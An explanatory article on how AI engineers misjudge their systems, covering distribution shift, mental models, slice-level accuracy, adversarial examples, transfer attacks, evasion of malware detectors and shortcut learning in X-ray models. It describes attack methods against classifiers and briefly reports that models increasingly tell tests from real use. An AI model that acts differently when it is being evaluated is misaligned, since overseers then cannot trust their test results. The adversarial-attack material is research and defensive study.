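# Mistaken mental models of AI held by the engineers who build it

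## What does it mean to misjudge an AI system?

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to predict how those systems will behave, and some of their predictions are wrong. An engineer may expect a program that reads chest X-rays to work equally well at every hospital, when it does badly at one of them. Another may assume that a model cannot fix a software bug that it can fix. Both engineers have misjudged a system, one by overestimating it and the other by underestimating it, and their mistakes will affect what they test, what they warn users about and whether they release the system.

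Someone can build an AI system without knowing what it does, because most current AI isn't programmed rule by rule. A programmer writes each rule of a tax calculator, but someone who builds a machine-learning system writes a procedure that extracts rules from data, and then has to find out what the procedure produced.

### Training, testing and use

To build a program that reads handwritten digits, engineers collect thousands of images and label each with the right digit. A training procedure goes through the images and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, a little at a time to bring its answers closer to the labels. The result is a trained model. Because a model can memorise the images it was trained on, the engineers test it on labelled images they kept out of training. The score on this held-out test is what engineers usually quote as a model's accuracy.

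If the test images and later ones are independent draws from the same distribution, the average error on the test is an unbiased estimate of the average error in use. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) gives this standard condition and describes an early case where it failed. In a handwriting competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, Census workers had written the training digits and high-school students wrote the official test digits. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out digits from the first group did substantially worse on the second. Yann LeCun later mixed both groups of writers across the training and test data to make MNIST, the digit collection many students of the field still start with. Mixing the groups fixed the mismatch between training and test data, but it didn't help users whose handwriting resembles neither group's.

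Engineers call such a difference between training data and the data of actual use a distribution shift. Language models face one that can't be removed by mixing other data into training, because they learn from old text and then work on text that people write later. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 openly available models on 12 collections of dated examples and found that the older a test result was, the worse it predicted later performance. Using only the latest year's score, instead of the average over all past years, cut the typical prediction error by about a third. Whether performance rose or fell on later material depended on the task. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got worse at predicting scientific citations and better at answering questions about the news. An engineer who relies on an old score may therefore overestimate or underestimate a model.

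Data can also shift for reasons other than time. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) examines programs that tell machine-written text from human text. RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model given further training for this task, matched or beat specialised detectors on held-out text from the same benchmark (a standard test collection) as its training data. It performed far worse on other benchmarks. Training on several benchmarks at once helped, but most of the problem remained. Part of the difficulty is that established corrections deal with only the observable part of a shift, as Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a survey of the science by an independent writing team with over 100 expert advisers, uses "evaluation gap" for the general problem that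 tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk afterwards.

The claim that a system "is 95% accurate" combines a measurement, the held-out score, with a belief about where people will use the system.

### The designer's model and the user's model

Such beliefs come from what psychologists call a mental model, a person's internal picture of how a system behaves. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman wrote that the purpose of a mental model is to let a person predict what the system will do by "running" the model mentally. Norman also watched people use pocket calculators and found their mental models incomplete and unstable. People who had used several calculators mixed up their features. Engineers who switch between versions of an AI model every few months presumably run the same risk.

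Three years later, Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, distinguished the designer's conception of a system, the Design Model, from the conception a user forms, the User's Model. The System Image is everything the built system presents to its user, including controls, displays, error messages and manuals. Users cannot see the Design Model, so they build their own model from the System Image alone. The machine itself, which Norman's earlier chapter calls the target system, is separate from all three, and the System Image can misrepresent it. Norman's refrigerator, for example, had one control labelled "freezer" and one labelled "fresh food", but neither directly controlled the temperature its label named.

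In this scheme, it is mostly the designer who understands the system, and good design conveys that understanding to the user. Machine learning changes this. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) redrew Norman's diagram for AI and noted that a learned model does not directly represent its developer's intent. Developers have to test the model to find out what it has learned. They still know a great deal that users do not, such as what data went in and what the training procedure rewarded. But when predicting which inputs the finished model will get wrong, they are much closer to Norman's user than to his designer, because they have to infer from whatever behaviour they happen to have seen.

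### The error boundary

Knowing how an AI system works is different from knowing when it errs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the second kind of knowledge formally. Let h(x) be the answer that a model h gives to an input x. The error boundary is a function f that maps each pair of x and h(x) to true if the answer is correct and false otherwise. A person's mental model of that boundary is a second function, m, which returns true for the inputs on which the person trusts the system. It uses x′, the features that the person can see, which may differ from the features the model uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips medication when the hospital's software has no record of it.

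Where f and m disagree, the person may trust a wrong answer or distrust a right one. The first mistake makes the news, but the second also wastes effort, because people redo work that the system had done correctly or never give it the work at all.

To study how people learn where an AI fails, Bansal and colleagues had online workers judge whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a simulated AI named Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice lost 16, and declining the advice earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only where Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. In one run, Marvin failed on every small circle and nowhere else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, then made another mistake on a red one, and settled on the correct rule only after about 45 rounds. When Marvin's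 errors were less regular, occurring on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of those that did not, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed near one half.

The participants were hired workers judging toy objects, and they got feedback after every decision, which engineers seldom get once a product has shipped. Engineers have better tools, but the boundary between what their models get right and wrong is far harder to describe than "small circles". An adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail, can look identical to one the model gets right. A list of trusted and distrusted inputs is therefore too crude for a real system, and a success rate for each kind of input is more useful.

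### Measuring the mistake slice by slice

A slice is a subset of inputs that share some property, such as images from one hospital or questions in one language. The gap on a slice is the accuracy the engineer expects minus the system's actual accuracy. A positive gap means the engineer overestimates the system on that slice, and a negative gap means they underestimate it.

Suppose a model is right on 98% of common cases and 68% of rare ones, and that common cases make up 90% of the test data. Its test score is 0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 68% = 95%. Now put the model to use somewhere where rare cases make up 40% of the work. Accuracy becomes 0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 68% = 86%. The model has not changed at all, yet its errors have gone from 5 in every 100 cases to 14. An engineer who knows only the 95%, and applies it everywhere, has these beliefs:

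| Slice | Share of test | Share of use | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 90% | 60% | 95% | 98% | −3 |
| Rare cases | 10% | 40% | 95% | 68% | +27 |
| All cases in use | – | 100% | 95% | 86% | +9 |

The same engineer is slightly too pessimistic about most inputs and far too optimistic about the rest, so no single label such as "overconfident" describes the engineer's misjudgment well.

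The example also contains two possible mistakes that are easy to confuse. Accuracy in use is 98 − 30r per cent, where r is the fraction of cases that are rare. An engineer can be wrong about the model's accuracy on common cases (98%) and rare cases (68%), or about r, which depends on how people use the model. Someone who knows both accuracies but wrongly assumes that r is 0.1 will still predict 95%. They need to look at what users send, because more testing of the model will not correct their estimate of r.

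Accuracy on rare slices is hard to measure. In a test set of 1,000 examples, only 100 are rare, and a score of 68% on 100 examples is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 59% to 77%. The range for the common cases is only about one point either way, so the engineer knows least about the slice where the model is worst. Often nobody has even defined that slice. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, note that practitioners often lack the labels needed to pick out meaningful groups. Algorithms can propose weak slices automatically, and Johnson's team showed 40 such proposals to 15 users to check whether people draw correct conclusions from them about where a model fails.

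An overall accuracy figure can do harm as well as leave out information, as an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues with 225 online participants shows. They told participants that an AI helper was 90% accurate, but made it right only 20% of the time on a chosen group of inputs. In a bird-naming task, that group was two similar woodpeckers, and participants who had the helper's answers did worse on them than those who had no helper. Telling participants about the helper's low accuracy on those birds improved their performance. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the same kind of statement did not improve participants' accuracy on the groups where the helper was weak, probably because knowing that the AI is unreliable does not tell anyone which reviews are fake.

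### Whose beliefs?

"Engineers" covers at least four groups with different information. Researchers who train models know the data and the method, and they see held-out scores daily. Data scientists who apply models know their own organisation's data, often better than the model's makers could. Developers who build products on another company's model have neither advantage, and must design their own system from the model's System Image, which consists of its documentation, published scores and replies. Evaluators test models they may not have built, and their particular risk is misjudging the test. The *International AI Safety Report* says that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. When they do, testing itself introduces a distribution shift.

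All four count as practitioners, but a finding about one may not hold for another. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a study in which researchers and non-research practitioners saw explanations of the same forecasting model. A larger share of the researchers trusted the model, while most of the other practitioners were neutral. Their answers do not show which group judged the model more accurately.

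Knowledge does not move easily inside a company either. *Zeno* (2023), a project on tools for testing models, interviewed 18 practitioners, and 14 of them described difficulty communicating a model's performance to managers and other colleagues. Engineers often ran their analyses in improvised scripts that nobody else saw. When a company releases a model that performs badly on one slice of the data, it is quite possible that someone there had the right mental model even though the person who approved the release did not.

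### What would prove that a belief was mistaken?

To show that an engineer misjudged a system, we need to know what the engineer believed and what the system does. The system's behavior is usually easier to establish.

A misjudgment is easiest to establish when someone wrote down a prediction before the result that was specific enough to be proven wrong, such as "at least 90% on scans from the new hospital". If the model then scores 70%, the prediction was indisputably wrong. One such case doesn't show how common the mistake is, and the writer may not have believed the prediction, since people who write project proposals have reasons to sound confident.

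Scored forecasts extend this to uncertain beliefs. If a person gives each of a hundred outcomes a 90% chance and only sixty occur, that person is overconfident, though no single miss could show it. Forecasts can thus show how far a group errs and in which direction, but only on questions that someone thought to ask, which leaves out failures that nobody imagined.

Surveys cover more people in less depth. They show how common a stated opinion is among those who chose to answer. Determining whether that opinion is false requires separate evidence about the system.

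Researchers who watch people work don't have to rely on what those people say, but they have to infer what they think, and the inference can be wrong. The calculator users Norman studied pressed the CLEAR key several times on machines that did not need it. Some of them knew the extra presses were unnecessary and made them for comfort, yet an onlooker would have concluded that they held a false belief about the machine. Norman therefore insisted on distinguishing a person's mental model from the scientist's conception of that model.

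Engineers can also reveal a belief about a system through their actions, without stating it. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe an agent they trained to play the Atari game Amidar. It seemed to dodge enemies by turning into a side street at the last moment, and the team wrote software to explain such moves. The explanations made no sense, and the researchers spent a long time debugging the software before they began to suspect the agent. They then removed enemies, moved the player and marked parts of the board as already visited, and the score plummeted every time. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations. The account is retrospective and includes no expected score written down in advance. The debugging makes it convincing, because people do not spend that long repairing the explanation software unless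 they believe the agent is sound.

Incident reports show that a system failed in use and sometimes describe the consequences. They are poor evidence of what its engineers believed, because the team may have expected the failure and accepted the risk, or one member may have known about the risk when the others did not.

If nobody recorded a belief, an investigator has to rely on memory, which shifts toward what happened. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied this in *I Knew It Would Happen*, using President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. People estimated the chances of various outcomes before the visits and were later asked without warning to recall their estimates. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, after three to six months 84% of them remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened.

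Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and the evidence for it is good but not uniform. In a related experiment published in 1975, Fischhoff tested whether learning an outcome changes how likely people think it had been. FORRT's public atlas of replications, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to repeat that experiment. One with 890 participants succeeded in 2021, and two others failed in 2024 and 2025. The memory effect matters more here, and Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) reproduced both effects in one experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, describe the bias as robust across many materials and tasks. None of these studies asked engineers to recall what they had expected of a model,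 but there is no obvious reason engineers would be exempt.

If expectations are not recorded beforehand, an engineer who expected a system to score 95% and then saw it score 86% will tend to remember having had doubts, so later interviews will undercount mistaken beliefs. But in published accounts, authors may exaggerate how surprised they were, because surprising results are valued more than expected ones. People who investigate others' failures also know the outcome. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, a paper on reviews of simulation exercises, warns that reviewers who know how a scenario ended may oversimplify its causes. The same doubt applies to an incident report that calls a failure foreseeable, unless it identifies someone who foresaw it.

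## What did adversarial examples reveal about researchers' assumptions?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, most of them at Google or New York University, expected a neural network that recognises objects well to withstand small changes to an image, because a small change cannot turn one kind of object into another. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that they could alter the answer for every image they tried, in every network they studied, with changes that people could hardly see.

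The same paper states the expectation and refutes it, so this is weaker evidence of a mistaken belief than a prediction recorded in advance would be. But the paper traces the belief to earlier work. One source is an assumption behind kernel methods, an older family of methods that judge a new input by its similarity to the training examples. The other is a set of published arguments for deep networks (those with many layers). Those arguments concerned hard cases, such as an object seen from a viewpoint missing from the training data, and took it for granted that a network would handle near-copies of its training images.

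### The smallest change that alters an answer

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the label that the network gives it. For some wrong label l, the researchers looked for the smallest change r that makes the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r staying between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the team minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss measures how far the network is from answering l, and c sets how heavily to penalise large changes. They searched over c for a small change that still produced the wrong label. The procedure resembles training, except that it adjusts the picture instead of the network's parameters.

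The results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show how much the direction of a change matters. When the team added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, the digits became hard to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Targeted changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. For AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, an average change of about 0.0065 across 64 photographs was enough to cause misclassification. AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs that the team published "ostrich".

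An engineer who tested the digit network with random noise would have concluded it was very robust. A held-out test would not have exposed its vulnerability to adversarial examples either. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these examples are so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, even though one lies close to nearly every image in it.

### Transfer between networks

The team had also expected the exact form of these changes to be an accident of training. A network starts from random parameters and learns from one particular sample of data, so its weak spots might be random too. To check, they split the MNIST training images in half and trained three networks. A and B learned from the first half but had different layer sizes. C had the same layout as A but learned from the second half. They then altered test images to fool A and gave them to all three networks.

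| Change to the test images | Size | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Same change, amplified | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

C misclassified 43% of the images altered to fool A, but only 2.7% of images with equally strong random noise. If weak spots were purely random, the two rates would be about the same. The two networks had no training images in common, so they must share something else, either patterns in the data or a tendency in how such networks learn. The smaller changes transferred much less well, so part of each network's weakness was its own. Researchers were still arguing in 2026 about how large each part is.

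### Do single units carry the meaning?

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also questioned the assumption that individual units have their own meanings. To interpret a network, researchers often picked one unit in a late layer and collected the images that activated it most. If those images had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, they took the unit to represent that feature. Szegedy and colleagues repeated the procedure with random combinations of units and got sets of images that looked just as coherent. They concluded that the meaning lies in a layer's activity as a whole, and pointed to similar findings for networks that represent words.

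The researchers' evidence consists of rows of pictures they judged by eye. This is thin support for a general claim, but it works well as a criticism of the method. Someone who identifies a "wheel unit" by looking at the images that activate it most has learned little if a random mixture of units would have produced an equally convincing set.

Later interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of trained networks, partly supported both views. Researchers compared units with labelled images and found that single units match human concepts more often than random combinations of units do. They also found many units that respond to several unrelated things, so much current work looks for meaningful combinations of units, using methods far more selective than picking combinations at random.

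### Too nonlinear or too linear?

A system is linear if its output changes in proportion to its input. When adversarial examples were first being explained, people commonly thought deep networks were highly nonlinear, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Extreme nonlinearity therefore became the first popular explanation. On this view, a network's responses vary so irregularly that small pockets of error lie everywhere between the correct answers.

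The 2013 results already contained evidence against that idea, because simple linear classifiers, which have no layers between the pixels and the answer, failed too. An average change of 0.062 reduced one linear classifier to 0% accuracy, and an average of 0.058 did the same to a network with two intermediate layers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that people often treated the results as a flaw of deep networks in particular, although linear classifiers had the same flaw. They proposed the opposite explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear systems.

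A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who can change each of n input values by at most ε can raise the score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. This raises the score by ε × (average size of a weight) × n, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single change gets larger.

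A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose the weights are all about 0.01 in size and ε is 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record. Each change then moves the score by only 0.00004, but together the changes move it by (1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9. In a classifier that converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic curve, that shift can take a probability from 5% to 95%. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical total would be (1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.015, almost 400 times smaller, which is why random noise does so little harm.

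Goodfellow and colleagues thought this arithmetic surprises people because "most of us have poor intuitions for high dimensional spaces". In three dimensions, there are never hundreds of tiny effects to add up. This explanation is plausible, but it is their reflection on themselves and their peers, and they did not test it.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the idea that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. If that was right, a single step should be enough to fool a network: moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. The paper called this the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The paper also tested averaging the answers of twelve networks trained from different random starting points,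 which should have reduced the effect of any one network's quirks. Attacks designed against the whole group still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

Linearity also helped explain transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool others. If the direction of a change matters more than its exact endpoint, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and networks that have learned similar weights will fail in the same regions. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a third type of model, which responds only near remembered examples, gave the same wrong answer in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" acknowledged that linearity did not account for all the shared mistakes.

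Later measurements contradicted the strict form of the theory, in which a network is linear around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks respond along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The two lay in different linear regions, and the response changed slope more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. But a response can change slope many times and still keep rising, so the finding is compatible with the idea that many small changes to an image add up to a large change in the response.

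### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many attacks work by altering patterns that help predict the label but that people cannot see. This disputes both earlier explanations, which treat an adversarial example as a malfunction in which something disrupts a network that has learned what a dog looks like.

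"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any measurable pattern in an input. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each image. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, so a fragile texture counts as much as an ear or a tail if it predicts the label equally well.

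To test the idea they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes such as frogs, dogs and trucks. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training image, and alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the image with the wrong class. To a person, the new training set consists of ordinary pictures with wrong labels.
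4. Train a new network on this set alone, and test it on normal images with correct labels.

If the alterations had been meaningless, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10%. It scored 63.3% when the researchers had picked the wrong classes at random. In a harder version they moved every class to one fixed wrong class, so that all the dogs might become "frogs". A network that learned the visible shapes from that set would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%. It must have learned much of what it knew about frogs from faint patterns that the alterations had added to pictures of other things, and the same patterns must be present in real photographs of frogs. (A network trained on the original images scored 95.3%.)

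Separately trained networks pick up the same invisible patterns, which explains why an attack on one network often fools others. The researchers trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those images.

Researchers also made a more basic mistake than believing in smoothness. They assumed that the information identifying a dog in a photograph is the information people use. An engineer who believes this will take a correct answer as a sign that the network has recognised the dog.

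#### Replies and later tests

Three months later, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) appeared in the online journal Distill, collecting six comments on the work and the original authors' answers. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical, but both independently reproduced the main experiment. Nobody reported a failed attempt.

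Goh, in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested a more ordinary explanation, that the alterations had added some visible features of the new class. He found that this contributed a little to the result in the version with random classes, but found no sign of it in the version with fixed ones. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's plain mistakes, which suggests that the effect is one case of a more general one, in which labels that look wrong to people still carry information.

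Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised the more serious objection. He built attacks that fooled one network while ten others, trained from fresh starting points, still gave the right answer as a group. The attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard method. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these attacks, the new network scored 2.5% on the real test, against 23.7% with standard attacks. So these alterations contained nothing worth learning and only exploited faults in one particular network.

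He also constructed a task with no fragile patterns, which was to tell black squares from white ones with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule could solve it and withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, but a network that he trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels was fooled by changes of 0.01. The original authors accepted both results and replied that they had never meant to say that every adversarial example comes from useful features, though their title had encouraged people to think so.

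Whether these patterns should be called real also depends on the training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made images that contained only the fragile patterns and used them to train networks with methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, in the worst case, the fragile patterns gave 31% of the accuracy that normal images gave, and robust patterns gave 79%. They concluded that the fragile patterns are shortcuts tied to training with labels.

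People can sometimes see these fragile features. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, computed the alteration for a photograph 2,700 times, using 270 networks and ten noisy copies of the image, and averaged the results. The average showed the outline of the object, often as a faint negative. People who saw only the averaged alteration picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, where guessing would give 5%. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had also proposed that many fragile features respond to small pieces of visible ones, like a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The alteration from a single network still looks like noise, so people could not have seen these features in an ordinary adversarial example.

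Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found both causes in the most recent of these studies, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They then sorted successful attacks by how much each changed the answers of four sister networks, which differed from the target only in their random starting point. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks hardly affected the sisters, so they exploited faults specific to the target. At 8/255 that share was 0.2%. Fixing such faults does not remove the rest of the problem. A training method that makes networks less sensitive to small shifts in their own parameters removed many of them, but accuracy under attack at 8/255 was still only 0.6%.

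### Who was surprised?

Adversarial examples surprised many researchers who trained deep networks to recognise images, but researchers who worked on spam filters had already been studying deliberately altered inputs for nine years. People often say the whole field was caught off guard, which overlooks this earlier work.

*Adversarial Classification*, published by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues in 2004, observed that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume that the data does not change in response to the system, whereas spammers change their messages to get past the filter. The paper treated filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption that the attacker knows everything about the filter, and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a linear filter to defeat it.

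Neural networks had also come under attack by 2013. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), presented at a conference in 2013, described an attack that altered inputs step by step in whichever direction most lowered the classifier's score for maliciousness. One target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords in them. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking it, and adding five to ten was nearly always enough to get past a linear detector. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had no access to the detector and practised on a substitute trained with only 100 files, which is an example of transfer, though the paper did not use that term.

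Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool in these experiments because their output changed too little in places to guide the search. When the team added a term that made the malicious files look more like legitimate ones, the networks failed as well. Security researchers had also been mistaken. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), these results contradicted an earlier report that nonlinear malware detectors could resist such attacks.

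In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) called it a misconception that adversarial machine learning began in 2014, and complained that researchers on deep networks were rediscovering well-known phenomena. Both had helped build the older field and had an interest in getting credit for it. But the earlier work does predate 2014, and a later survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), also found that researchers publishing on deep networks seemed unaware of it.

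Even so, some of the surprise was justified. A spammer's message only has to remain readable, and an altered PDF only has to run. When Biggio and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a "7", the alteration was visible. This older work gave little reason to expect that changes too small to see would defeat the best image classifiers, or that the same changes would also fool a network trained on entirely different pictures. It did give good reason to doubt that a high test score is any guide to performance on inputs chosen to cause an error, and the researchers who did that work could have told the vision community so. Nobody surveyed either group at the time, so the share of researchers who held the mistaken belief is unknown.

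### How robust are image classifiers now?

The main defence is still one that the early papers tried. In adversarial training, engineers keep generating attacks against the network while it learns, and train it to answer them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in 2014 to cut a digit classifier's error under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Crawford and colleagues give figures from 2026 for one widely used type of network on CIFAR-10:

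| Largest change to any pixel | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

For networks with ordinary training, the expectation of 2013 is still about as wrong as it ever was. Adversarial training helps a great deal against small changes, but it lowers accuracy on untouched images by six percentage points. A change of 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white, still makes the adversarially trained network fail on roughly 30 in every 100 images that it would otherwise get right.

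These results are for a standard network on small pictures, from a team that was studying how attacks work, not trying to set a record. They also come from a single attack method. A stronger attack could only lower them, and even careful researchers easily use a weak one by accident, which has made a number of defences look better than they were. The second half of the 2019 work had this problem. Ilyas and colleagues had also tried to remove the fragile patterns from a training set, and reported that ordinary training on the resulting set gave a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues used a more reliable set of attacks and found only limited robustness. In the 2026 replication, a network trained this way kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255.

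## How can a model succeed for reasons its builders did not suspect?

A model can do well on a held-out test by using a pattern that has little to do with the task its builders intended. Ilyas and colleagues found patterns of this kind that were too faint for people to see. Others are visible, such as a caption in the corner of a photograph, but builders miss them because nobody looks through a hundred thousand images one by one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that scores well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

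### Two hospitals and two rules

Suppose engineers train a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Half the images come from hospital A, where 90% of the patients are ill, and half from hospital B, where 5% are. Two things in each image predict the label: shadows in the lungs, and marks that give away the hospital, such as the lettering its technicians use. A model that recognises only the hospital, and calls everyone at A ill and everyone at B healthy, has an accuracy of

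0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 95% = 92.5%

The engineers hold back some images for testing, but those come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions, so the model scores about 92.5% on them too.

A second model might ignore the hospital, read the lungs, and be right about 90% of both ill and healthy patients. It would score 90% on the same test, so an engineer who picks the higher score would pick the model that has learned nothing about lungs. Using both clues wouldn't improve on the first model's 92.5%. At hospital B, 4.5% of patients are ill and seem to have shadows, while 9.5% are healthy and seem to have them, so "healthy" is still the better guess for a patient with apparent shadows. At hospital A, patients whose lungs seem clear are as likely to be ill as healthy, so changing the guess for them from "ill" to "healthy" wouldn't raise accuracy.

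At a third hospital, the lung reader should still be right about 90% of the time. The other model has no rule for this hospital. If the new images resemble those from B, it will label every patient healthy, including those with pneumonia.

Checking the accuracy at each hospital separately would not reveal the problem, because the model is right on 90% of the images at A and 95% at B. The engineers would have to look at the healthy patients at A and the ill patients at B, where the model is wrong every time. Those two groups together make up only 7.5% of the images.

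A model tends to learn whichever rule is easier. Lettering looks the same in every image from a hospital, whereas pneumonia takes many forms. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that the usual training procedure favours simple functions, and that the most common measure of error does little to drive further learning once a network has found a simple predictor. They demonstrated the effect with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could separate them by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, which searches for the same patterns all over an image, could not have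 taken this shortcut.

### Shortcuts in hospital data

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found something close to the two-hospital example in real data. They assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in a network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

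A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on held-out images from both hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored lower on each training hospital alone, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Recognising the hospital explains the higher combined score, because it helps only when the test ranks patients from different hospitals against each other. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

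To test the cause, the researchers drew five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
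| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the best held-out score did worst in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by almost 0.1. But the gap between the two tests was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets and absent in the balanced one.

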